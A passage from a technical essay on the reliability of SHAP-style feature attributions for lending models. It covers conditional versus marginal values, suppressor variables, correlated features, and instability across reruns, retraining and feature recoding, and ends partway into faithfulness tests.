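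To test how much unrealistic inputs distort explanations, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to identify these unusual cases with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation should give the five largest values to the first five features. The marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the unusual cases when the features had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Errors were far less common with conditional values. The marginal method created new outliers by mixing features from different cases, then averaged the model's outputs for them.

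This is better evidence than the experiments with linear models, because the correct answer comes from the way the data were generated rather than from either formula. The model could have relied on a different pattern from the one used to generate the data, but its perfect accuracy makes that unlikely.

Frye and colleagues also show that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, the conditional v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the features in S. To check this on survey data about drug use, they trained 1,024 models to predict LSD use, one for each combination of ten other drugs, and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model that used all ten. When a model's predictions are close to the true probabilities, its conditional values therefore describe which features predict the outcome, regardless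 of which features the model uses.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because each has a serious fault. Conditional values take a lot of computation to estimate, and the paper finds that they also depend on how many columns count as features. For example, the lender's model from earlier scored an applicant at 80, with Shapley values of 50 for a missed payment and 30 for a large debt. Suppose the lender now stores the debt in two fields that always agree.

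The missed payment comes before both debt fields in a third of the possible orders, where it adds 40 points, and it adds 60 in the rest. Its Shapley value therefore rises to 53.3, and each debt field gets 13.3. The debt as a whole loses 3.3 points because of a change in record-keeping. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about a protected attribute and a perfect proxy. Two fairness auditors of what is effectively one model can produce different figures if only one counts the proxy as a separate feature.

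### Choosing a version for the purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general, as marginal values are true to the model and conditional values to the data. To show what being true to the model means, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking, because conditional values give some credit to features that barely affect the output.

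This test also favours marginal values by design, because in a linear model replacing a feature with its mean removes exactly its marginal value. It does show that an applicant who acted on conditional values would put some of her effort into changing facts the model doesn't use.

Their second example concerns scientific discovery. They took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. A biologist looking for genes to test does not care which member of a group the Lasso kept.

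Marginal values are usually the better choice for accountability. A refusal letter that names a feature the model never used misstates the basis for the decision, however well that feature predicts default. Marginal values also suit a developer looking for the cause of a strange prediction. Conditional values suit a lender or regulator that wants to know which facts about borrowers help predict default, provided that the model fits the data well and nobody reads the answer as causal. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values can also alert an auditor to proxies, but add that simpler tools such as correlation analysis can too. In one of their examples, a model predicted death within five years without using body mass index, but body mass index still had a nonzero conditional value because it correlates with features such as waist size.

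The provider should state whether it used conditional or marginal values, not just name the software. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP's definition uses conditional expectations, while its algorithm computes marginal ones. They class the original TreeSHAP as conditional, yet Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the marginal values. Even specialists mix up the labels, as when *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the work of Aas and colleagues, who developed ways to estimate conditional values, as an example of the interventional approach. Writing down the formula for v(S) avoids this confusion.

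### Suppressor variables

Some features, which statisticians call suppressor variables, get credit under both versions although they have no relation to the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The outcome z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is a noisy measurement of z, x₁ = z + η, and the second is just the noise, x₂ = η. Nobody can predict z from x₂ alone, but subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise, so the model x₁ − x₂ is right every time.

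When z = 1 and η = −3, the features are −2 and −3. The marginal values are −2 for the measurement and 3 for the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the conditional values are about 0.27 and 0.73. In both versions, the feature that is unrelated to the outcome gets the larger value.

Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general version in which the noise in the two features has correlation c. The suppressor's marginal value is proportional to c, so it is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. LIME and Integrated Gradients also assign importance to the suppressor, and the nearest counterfactual changes it along with the informative feature. A suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the feature it corrects, so dropping features with low values doesn't solve the problem.

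*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified equation, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 points to diabetes in someone who has eaten nothing, but it is the expected reading for someone without diabetes who has eaten 100 grams of carbohydrate. For a given glucose reading, a good model therefore lowers the predicted risk as carbohydrate intake rises, and carbohydrate gets a negative attribution. A reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

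Whether the attribution is wrong depends on the question it is meant to answer. Wilming and colleagues use a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and by that definition the attribution is wrong. But the model does use the carbohydrate figure, and an explanation that gave it zero would hide this. A patient whose record contained the wrong breakfast would want to know that the error had affected the result. The patient also needs a sentence explaining that the model uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading.

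The danger is greater when someone acts on the explanation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual may lead a person to change a suppressor, which cannot affect the outcome in the real world. A reviewer might also make the model less accurate by removing a suppressor that looks irrelevant.

Some methods give suppressors zero attribution in this setting. One, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, so it evaluates each feature separately. Martin and Haufe object that such measures miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if an outcome occurs whenever exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin alone predicts the outcome, but together they determine it.

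### A simulation by Bank of England staff

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, tests how well common methods cope with correlated features. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit-risk data. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

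They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. To each model they applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking implied by the weights used to generate the outcome, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

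With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for all four methods. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. One or more of the three true main drivers sometimes dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no true weight moved up.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their design cannot establish that, because the true ranking comes from the process that generated the data, not from the fitted models. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether the model describes the data correctly from whether the explainer describes the model correctly. The simulation combines these two questions. When features are correlated, a model can predict well while putting weight on the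 wrong member of a pair. An accurate explanation of that model would disagree with the true ranking, and the simulation would count it as a failure.

The linear regression makes it possible to separate the two kinds of error. Its marginal Shapley values follow directly from its fitted coefficients, so the correct explanation of the fitted model can be computed exactly. If SHAP's ranking matched the ranking from these values but not the true one, the error would come from the regression or from how the true ranking was defined. Cickovic and Serafino do not report this comparison, though it would be simple to add.

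The simulation is still a good warning to anyone who treats a SHAP ranking as a list of the causes of default, because the ranking misleads them whichever stage introduced the error. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% made this mistake, drawing conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. In their simulations, explanations often failed to match the true effects even when the features were independent. This is partly because the formula for linear models gives a feature that raises the outcome a negative value for anyone below the average. Ragodos and colleagues also found that averaging the explanations of several accurate models helped somewhat, which makes sense if different models pick different members of a correlated group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining alone can reverse the order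 of two such features in breast-cancer data.

### Reporting groups of features

The simplest remedy is to give one number to a group of correlated features. The calculation treats the group as a single feature, so its members are always present or absent together. In the example with identical features, the group containing x₁ and x₂ gets 2 under all four models, whether the analyst uses marginal or conditional values. If the loan amount and monthly repayment are grouped, the software replaces both with values from the same background case, so it never combines a huge loan with a tiny repayment.

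Adding up the members' separate Shapley values can give a different result from treating the group as one feature. When the lender stored the debt in two fields, their separate values added up to 26.7. As a group, the two fields get 30, the same value the debt got when it had only one field. Grouping therefore also keeps the attribution from depending on how many columns describe the same fact.

Grouping features loses detail. If a group contains both a protected attribute and its proxy, its value is 2 whether the model reads the attribute or only the proxy, and the auditor has to query the model to find out which. An applicant who learns that "credit behaviour" lowered her score by 30 points doesn't know which entry in her file to check. The provider can reduce this problem by listing the group's members and their recorded values beside the total.

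Someone also has to define the groups. Cickovic and Serafino suggest headings such as socioeconomic status, credit behaviour, stability and demographics, but acknowledge that with many correlated variables, defining meaningful groups can become a research task in itself. A provider should fix the groups before seeing the results, because otherwise it could split an embarrassing group in two or hide one feature in a large group. The groups may still be correlated with each other, so the provider must also choose between marginal and conditional values for them.

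Another option is to remove redundant features before training. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* recommends a version of this that starts with the 25 features SHAP ranks highest and removes the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair. It never removes a top-ten feature, because doing so often made the model worse. Correlated pairs therefore remain within the top ten, the features most likely to appear in a refusal letter.

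A provider can also choose a model that shares weight among correlated features, such as an Elastic Net. When Chen and colleagues used this linear model instead of the Lasso in their gene experiment, the marginal values recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop.

### Estimating conditional values

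Conditional Shapley values take a lot of computation because each group of present features needs its own estimate of how the absent features are distributed. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, describe two approaches. The first estimates the distribution of the absent features, draws samples from it and averages the model's outputs. To estimate the distribution, an analyst might assume that the features follow a normal distribution, look for similar people in the training data, or train a generative model to produce plausible values.

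The second approach estimates v(S) by training another model to predict the original model's output from the features in S. This works because v(S) is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. Training a separate model for each group of features tends to be most accurate, but the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable.

Olsen and Christensen reduced the computation needed by using TabPFN, a network that was pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets and can make predictions for a new table without further training. It gave the best results in most of their tests and was only slightly worse in the others. However, they used small numbers of features so that they could cover every group of features. Explaining a credit model with 100 features would also require sampling the groups, which adds another source of error.

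The larger problem for accountability is that the explanation now depends on a second model, which may be wrong. In simulations by Olsen and Christensen, methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data did very well when the data were normal and notably worse when they were not. Frye and colleagues offer a check that works on real data, which measures how closely the estimated v(S) predicts the model's actual outputs across many groups of features. On the drug survey, where they could calculate the best possible error as 0.0436, a model trained to predict v(S) directly had an error of 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for the marginal method. A provider that reports conditional values should also report this error, since an auditor has no other easy way to judge the values.

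### Using a causal graph

A causal graph shows which features affect which others, so an analyst who has one can explain why two features are correlated, not just how strongly. Researchers have proposed several ways to use this information. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, keep the conditional v(S) but allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) allows every order and redefines v(S) as the average output if someone set the features in S to the applicant's values in the real world. Janzing and colleagues also use the term "intervention", but they mean changing only the model's inputs.

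The choice of graph affects the result a great deal. For the first example, with f = x₁, a correlation of 0.8 and an applicant at (2,2), the values of x₁ and x₂ are:

| Reason for the correlation | Asymmetric values | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.4 and 1.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 |
| A third factor causes both | 1.2 and 0.8 | 2 and 0 |

The model is the same in every row. If x₂ is sex and x₁ is income, the second row is the most plausible of the three, since income does not affect a person's sex. The asymmetric method then assigns 80% of the score to sex. This could help an auditor who wants to include every indirect effect of sex on the score, though it counts effects that a lender might be able to justify along with those it could not. Two financial features, such as savings and debt, may each affect the other, which a graph without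 loops cannot represent.

Martin and Haufe use the graph to deal with suppressors. When they assess one feature, they treat the others as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. In the diabetes example, a glucose level set by hand would reveal nothing about what normally causes it, so carbohydrate is no longer associated with diabetes and gets an attribution of zero. The calculation concerns the relation between the features and the outcome, so it corrects a misreading of the data but doesn't describe how a particular model uses the carbohydrate value.

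Their method needs a correct graph and assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once. Observational data alone generally cannot establish the graph, and Cickovic and Serafino note that most practical projects do not have one. The lender would have to rely on expert judgement, and an applicant's expert could reasonably reverse some of the arrows.

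## Checking that the explanation survives a rerun, a retraining and a recoding

Running the same procedure twice can produce different reasons for the same refusal, even after a provider has settled on a baseline, a way to fill in absent features and a set of feature groups. Hwang and colleagues give an example from German credit data, in which a neural network confidently rated an applicant as a bad risk. They ran SHAP twice on that prediction, without changing the model or the applicant's record. In one run, the three most important features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the other, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

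One case can have several explanations that are all valid outputs of the method but differ in substance, which Hwang and colleagues call explanation multiplicity. The variation comes from random sampling in the explainer, randomness in training the model, and the choice of how to record a feature such as age. A provider should test for each source separately, because more computation reduces only the sampling noise.

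### Rerunning the explainer

Programs generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Hwang and colleagues use one seed to train the model and another to run the explainer. If they keep the model and change the explainer's seed, any difference in the explanation comes from the explainer. If they retrain the model with a new seed and keep the explainer's seed, any difference comes from the model.

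The January 2026 version of their paper applies this design to three datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining |
| ACS Income (US census survey) | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer |

The tests covered decision trees, random forests, the gradient-boosting program XGBoost, two kinds of neural network and the pre-trained network TabPFN. Explanations of the two neural networks varied more than those of the tree-based models and TabPFN. But whether training or the explainer caused more of the variation depended more on the size of the dataset than on the kind of model. Training on a few hundred cases can produce quite different models. Models trained on 46,000 cases are much alike, but the explainer still uses 100 background cases to represent the whole population. A later version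 of the paper adds a dataset of 45,000 borrowers and finds the same pattern, with some exceptions among models trained on small datasets. It also warns that the explainer's seed does not control all of its randomness.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads report a similar result for a small dataset in *The Attribution Impossibility*. The data cover 569 breast tumours and 30 features, which make 435 pairs. When they explained one neural network 20 times with different background cases, 11% of the pairs had an unstable order. Raising the number of background cases from 50 to 200 reduced this to 4%. When they trained 20 networks, 87% of the pairs had an unstable order. Their rankings average over many patients, which cancels some of the explainer's noise, so the contrast would probably be smaller for a single patient.

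Sampling noise is the easiest part to reduce. For many tree-based models, a provider can remove it altogether by computing exact values with a fixed set of background cases. Hwang and colleagues used KernelSHAP for every model to keep the comparison fair, so their results for trees include noise that a lender could avoid. For other models, the provider can reduce the noise by using more background cases and averaging several runs. In the later version of the paper, a single run explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. Repeating that five times for every customer takes a lot of computing time, but for one contested refusal it takes less than a minute.

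Fixing the seed makes the numbers reproducible only by repeating the same random draw, so they still depend on that draw. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem with K-means, which replaces the background data with a few typical cases. It reduced the variation between runs, but its explanations sometimes differed sharply from those based on the full training data.

### Measuring how much an explanation has changed

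Whether an explanation counts as stable depends on the measure. For explanations that people read as short lists, Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard distance:

$$D=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard distance between the lists of top-ranked features from two runs is 1 minus the fraction of all the listed features that appear in both lists. Two top-three lists that share two features contain four different features, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The distance is 0.8 if they share one feature and 1 if they share none.

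Suppose an applicant's score is 30 points above average, and six features contribute 5.1, 5.1, 5.1, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9 points. In a second run, the first three contribute 4.9 points each and the other three 5.1. Each value has changed by only 0.2 points, and the Euclidean distance between the two explanations, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, is about 0.5 points. Yet the two top-three lists share no features, so their Jaccard distance is 1, the maximum.

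An applicant who received only the names of the top three features would see two unrelated explanations. If the applicant also received the attribution scores, they would see that six features counted about equally. The problem comes from cutting the list at three, so more computation would not fix it.

Hwang and colleagues found something like this in the German credit data, where one leading feature stood above a group of nearly equal ones. In the census data, the values of the leading features themselves varied a lot. This is more serious because it affects even readers who have the numbers. In both datasets, the Euclidean distance often stayed near zero while the Jaccard distance was high.

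Explanations can be unstable even when the model is confident in its prediction. Hwang and colleagues kept each model fixed and compared cases with a predicted probability above 90% or below 10% with cases between 40% and 60%. The attributions for the confident predictions varied less in absolute terms, but they were also smaller on average, so a little noise could still reorder them, and the lists of the top three features remained unstable. A lender therefore still needs to run the check for applicants whom the model rejects with high confidence.

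Hwang and colleagues compare the results with random baselines to judge how much disagreement is too much. For rankings, the baseline is the distance between two randomly disturbed copies of the same ranking. The Jaccard distances often came close to this baseline, but some of that closeness is built in, because the amount of disturbance was chosen partly to match the variation already observed. A provider would do better to set a limit based on how the explanation is used, for example that the first reason in a refusal letter must be the same in at least 19 of 20 runs.

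### Retraining the model

The choice of measure also matters for retraining. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. They retrained each model 20 times, with a new split of the data each time, and compared the five most important features. The average Jaccard similarity between the lists (one minus the Jaccard distance) was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. When they compared rankings of all 47 features instead, logistic regression was the most stable, ahead of both tree-based models. In the tree-based models, many features had almost no influence and kept changing places. Those changes would not affect a refusal letter that names only the main reasons.

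Models of different kinds agreed less. Their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, but their top-five lists had an average similarity of only 0.44. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found that neural networks that agreed on predictions did not always agree on explanations. The random starting weights caused more variation than any other factor tested.

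Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every feature above or below every other, with no ties.

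Suppose a lender's data include income and debt-to-income ratio, which are correlated. Training might produce equally good models that differ in which of the two features has the larger attribution. By the theorem, no ranking can then have all three properties.

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the model that relies more on the debt ratio, but a ranking that is faithful to that model must put the debt ratio first. If the ranking starts with the debt ratio instead, the same argument applies to the other model.

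The proof doesn't depend on SHAP, so the theorem covers any attribution method for which two such models exist. Such models must exist when the two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the features' roles in a model then reverses their attributions without changing its accuracy. If the training procedure also favors neither feature, each order comes up half the time.

Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make them so. In data from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between borrowers' age and the length of their credit history. But age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as length of credit history, and always ranked above it. None of the correlated pairs in that dataset was unstable.

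The paper's main illustration is a hypothetical credit model in which income ranks first in about half of 20 retrainings and debt-to-income ratio ranks first in the others. A refused applicant would read "insufficient income" or "excessive debt-to-income ratio" depending on the seed. When Caraker and colleagues simulated such data, the effect was much weaker, with the two features trading places only 8% of the time even at a correlation of 0.99.

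In another simulation, they invented 10,000 loan applicants with five correlated kinds of pay, including salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. The most common change was between salary and bonus. Many applicants would not mind which of the two was given as the reason. A provider that reported all five as one group, "pay", would avoid most of these changes.

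To find out how common instability is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

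The paper's introduction states that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey does not show this, since a swap between two minor features was enough for a dataset to count. The paper also calls 68% conservative, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But the figure could be too high, since by the paper's own calculation a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. In a dataset with ten such pairs, at least one would cross it slightly more than half the time if the pairs were independent. The survey is good evidence that instability is common in benchmark data, but not that it usually affects the reasons a lender would report.

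Gradient boosting is especially prone to this problem because it builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. When two features are correlated, the one used first accounts for most of the signal they share, and the other adds little. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), tested a single model with one long sequence of trees, as many as in a collection of separately trained models combined. The single model's attributions were the least reproducible of any method compared, so a lender cannot solve the problem by adding trees to one model.

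### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up the complete ranking. The provider retrains the model several times and computes each feature's importance in every model, as the average size of its SHAP values over many cases. For each pair of correlated features, the provider then calculates

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt M}$$

where D̄ is the average difference in importance between the two features over M models and s is the standard deviation of that difference. If Z is below 1.96, the order is unsettled. The provider then trains more models, typically 25 in all, and averages the importances over them. If the average still cannot separate two features, the provider reports a tie.

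Suppose the lender trains five models and, for each one, subtracts the importance of the debt ratio from that of income. The differences are 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. Their average is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so Z is about 1.1, which is too small to establish which feature is more important.

The number of models needed to get the order right on average is

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\bigr)^2$$

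Here Δ is the true gap in average importance, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between models, and δ is the acceptable probability that the average puts the features in the wrong order. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 5%, the squared term is 1.645², or about 2.71. With σ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, the result is 2.71 × 4 = 10.8, so the lender needs 11 models, or 22 to reduce the risk to 1%.

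The number of models the formula requires depends heavily on the gap, and five models give only a rough estimate of it. If the true gap were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the lender would need 44 models. Caraker and colleagues calculate that the hardest pair in the breast-cancer data requires about 120. With 25 models averaged, the order of that pair still changed 30% of the time.

Meeting the formula also does not guarantee passing the Z test. With 11 models, the expected Z in the lender's example is about 1.7, so the lender would still report a tie more often than not. The expected Z reaches 1.96 with 16 models. The 1.96 threshold is too lenient for five models, and the usual small-sample correction raises it to 2.78.

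A high Z shows that the order of the averages is settled, but the next retrained model may still reverse it. The probability of a reversal is

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

which is 31% in this example. Training 100 models would raise Z to about 5 and leave that probability at 31%. Caraker and colleagues advise that a single model's ranking is reliable for pairs that pass the test, but this does not follow from their own formula. A provider that wants to rely on one model should look at the reversal rate itself.

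Averaging makes the reported ranking more reproducible. In the companion paper, it raised a stability score from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast-cancer data and from 0.840 to 0.964 on the superconductor data. On California house prices, where rankings were already steady, the score rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. In the simulation with five kinds of pay, every refused applicant got a stable main reason, although in 12.3% of cases that reason was a tie.

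### Explaining one model or an average of many

The lender in the example used only one model to refuse the applicant. If that model relied mainly on the debt ratio but most of the retrained ones relied mainly on income, the explanation averaged over all 25 gives the wrong reason for this refusal.

Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining what a particular model learned from explaining what the training procedure tends to learn, and they intend averaging for the second purpose. They also note that a fixed model keeps its ranking until someone retrains it. For debugging a model in use, they suggest showing its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Yet for letters to refused applicants, they recommend the averaged ranking, with income and debt ratio given as joint reasons.

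An averaged ranking that ties income and debt ratio is hard to accept as an explanation of an individual decision, because the tie may be true of the training procedure but false of the model that refused the applicant. The lender should report the attributions of the model it used. It can add that equally good models would have ranked the two features differently, which could help an applicant argue that the refusal was arbitrary. The averaged ranking is better suited to general claims, such as a statement in a validation report that income matters more than debt across the lender's credit models.

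A lender can also remove the conflict by basing its decisions on the average score of all 25 models. Because Shapley values are linear, the attributions for the average score equal the average of the models' attributions, provided they are all calculated with the same background data. The averaged explanation then describes exactly the score behind the refusal. The lender would have to average the applicant's own positive and negative values, not the overall importances used in the Z test. It would also have to run all 25 models on every application.

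When a model is rerun, retrained or recoded, the order of feature importances averaged over thousands of borrowers can stay the same while the ranking for one borrower changes. Anyone checking a particular refusal should therefore also compare that applicant's attributions before and after the change.

### Recoding a feature

Two analysts can also get different attributions from the same model because they record a feature differently. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained one prediction from a model of census incomes. With age recorded in years, it was the most important feature, and its attribution was 0.99. Without changing the model, they then divided ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of its band. The attribution for age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

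For example, suppose a model adds one point of risk for each year that an applicant is under 50, and the background data consist of four people aged 30, 40, 40 and 50. Ann, who is 30, scores 20 points against an average of 10, so her age has an attribution of 10. Now the provider sorts ages into "under 50" and "50 or over" and replaces each age with the median of its band. Ann's age becomes 40, which lowers her score to 10, and the average falls to 7.5. Her age now has an attribution of only 2.5, because three of the four background cases have the same recorded age as she does.

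An auditor can catch this by comparing the attributions with the lender's records. The new attribution is for a score of 10, but Ann's actual score was 20, so the provider explained the wrong input.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues use a looser check, testing only whether the attributions still add up to the same yes-or-no decision. When they chose age bands to make age look unimportant, 88.6% of the explanations passed with two bands and about 94.7% with six. Comparing the totals with the actual scores would be stricter, because a total can give the right decision and still be many points off the score.

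Banding age before training, by contrast, produces a new model that ignores age differences within a band. In experiments that did this, the importance of age grew with the number of bands. For people whose most important feature was age, banding often lowered its rank by three to five places. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. The dataset has only eight features, so a change that large is possible only if the software ranks each category, such as each occupation, separately.

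They found similar effects for race. The average importance of race fell when they merged all racial groups but one, whichever group they left out. As with the census model that Frye and colleagues retrained to ignore sex, an auditor should not read the lower value as a sign of more equal treatment.

The best protection is to treat the encoding as part of the model. In their work on reruns, Hwang and colleagues connect the encoder to the model. The explainer varies the original record, and the encoder converts each variant before the model scores it. This gives one attribution for age, however many bands the model uses. It also prevents the explainer from filling in yes-or-no columns separately and creating an applicant who is both a smoker and a non-smoker. An auditor who receives only the encoded data cannot do this, and should ask for the original records and the encoding program.

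## Testing whether the explanation reflects the model

An explanation can stay the same on every rerun and still be wrong about the model. A lender that gave "insufficient income" as the main reason in every refusal letter would have perfectly stable explanations, even if its model relied on other features. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately from stability, which is difficult because nobody has the correct explanation of a complex model to compare with.

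Researchers have proposed many indirect tests that often disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to what people take an explanation to claim. One reader may treat attributions of 50 and 30 as a prediction of how the score would change, another as a ranking, and another as identifying the feature that mattered most. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so a provider should decide which one it is making before choosing a test.

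### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test, such as the one Chen and colleagues ran on loan applicants, removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the output curve counts as a pass. An insertion test starts with all features absent and restores them in the same order, and the output should rise quickly.

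The lender's model gives the refused applicant 40a + 20b + 20ab = 80 points, with Shapley values of 50 for the missed payment and 30 for the large debt. Removing the missed payment by setting it to 0 lowers the score to 20, and removing the debt the same way lowers it to 40. Removing the missed payment causes the larger drop, so the Shapley ranking passes the test.

Now suppose the tester fills in removed features from background data in which half the people have missed a payment and one in ten has a large debt. Removing the missed payment leaves an average of 50 points, because half the replacements give 80 and half give 20. Removing the debt leaves an average of 44. Removing the debt now causes the larger drop, so the same ranking fails the test.

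Both verdicts are valid. Missed payments are common among these people and large debts are rare, so the debt distinguishes this applicant more. Shapley values computed with the same background data also rank the debt higher. If the two facts are independent, the debt gets 31.5 and the missed payment 25.5, and that ranking passes the new test. Testers who use the explainer's own replacement values are therefore mostly checking its arithmetic. If they use other values, they are testing the explanation against a different question from the one it answers.

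In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) call the replacement value a policy choice that depends on the study's purpose. They also prove that ranking features by their exact Shapley values does not always give the best curve. Suppose a model adds 10 points for one feature and 12 points for having two other features together. The Shapley values are 10, 6 and 6. Deleting the features in that order takes the score from 22 to 12 and then to 0. Deleting one of the paired features first and then the 10-point feature takes the score from 22 to 10 and then to 0, which is a better curve because the score falls faster. The Shapley ranking always gives the best curve in logistic regression and in models that simply add up their features.

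Deletion tests also use only the order of the features. Attributions of 79 and 1 would pass as easily as 50 and 30.

The choice of replacement matters just as much for images. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on handwritten digits. When they replaced pixels with random noise, the plain slope had the best score, 20.2 (lower is better), and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, had the worst, 25.2. When they blurred the pixels instead, relevance propagation had the best score, 19.3. A tester can also choose how many pixels to remove at a time and how to summarise the curve. Someone who wants a particular method to rank first can try accepted settings until it does. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods across many settings, which would make such a search less useful.

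Removing features also creates inputs that the model never saw in training, and the output may fall for that reason alone. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows this problem by including random masking in a comparison of image methods. It attributes the fall in output partly to lost information and partly to the isolated pixels that remain. A provider should at least compare its ranking with random orders, since a rapid fall is little evidence for the ranking if removing features in random order causes a similar one.

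Testing an explanation by removing the features it lists can give the opposite result from testing it by keeping only those features. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, an applicant has both, and the explanation lists only the bankruptcy. The explanation fails the comprehensiveness test, which requires the output to fall when the listed features are removed, because the lender would still refuse the applicant over the default. It passes the sufficiency test, which requires the listed features to produce the same output on their own, because the bankruptcy is enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

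### Small changes to the input

Infidelity, a measure proposed by Yeh and colleagues, checks the size of the attributions as well as their order:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is a change to the input and φ is the list of attributions. The first term is the drop in output that the attributions predict, the bracket is the actual drop, and a low average error counts as a pass. For the lender's applicant, the Shapley values can be compared with the coefficients that LIME approaches when its neighbourhood is very small:

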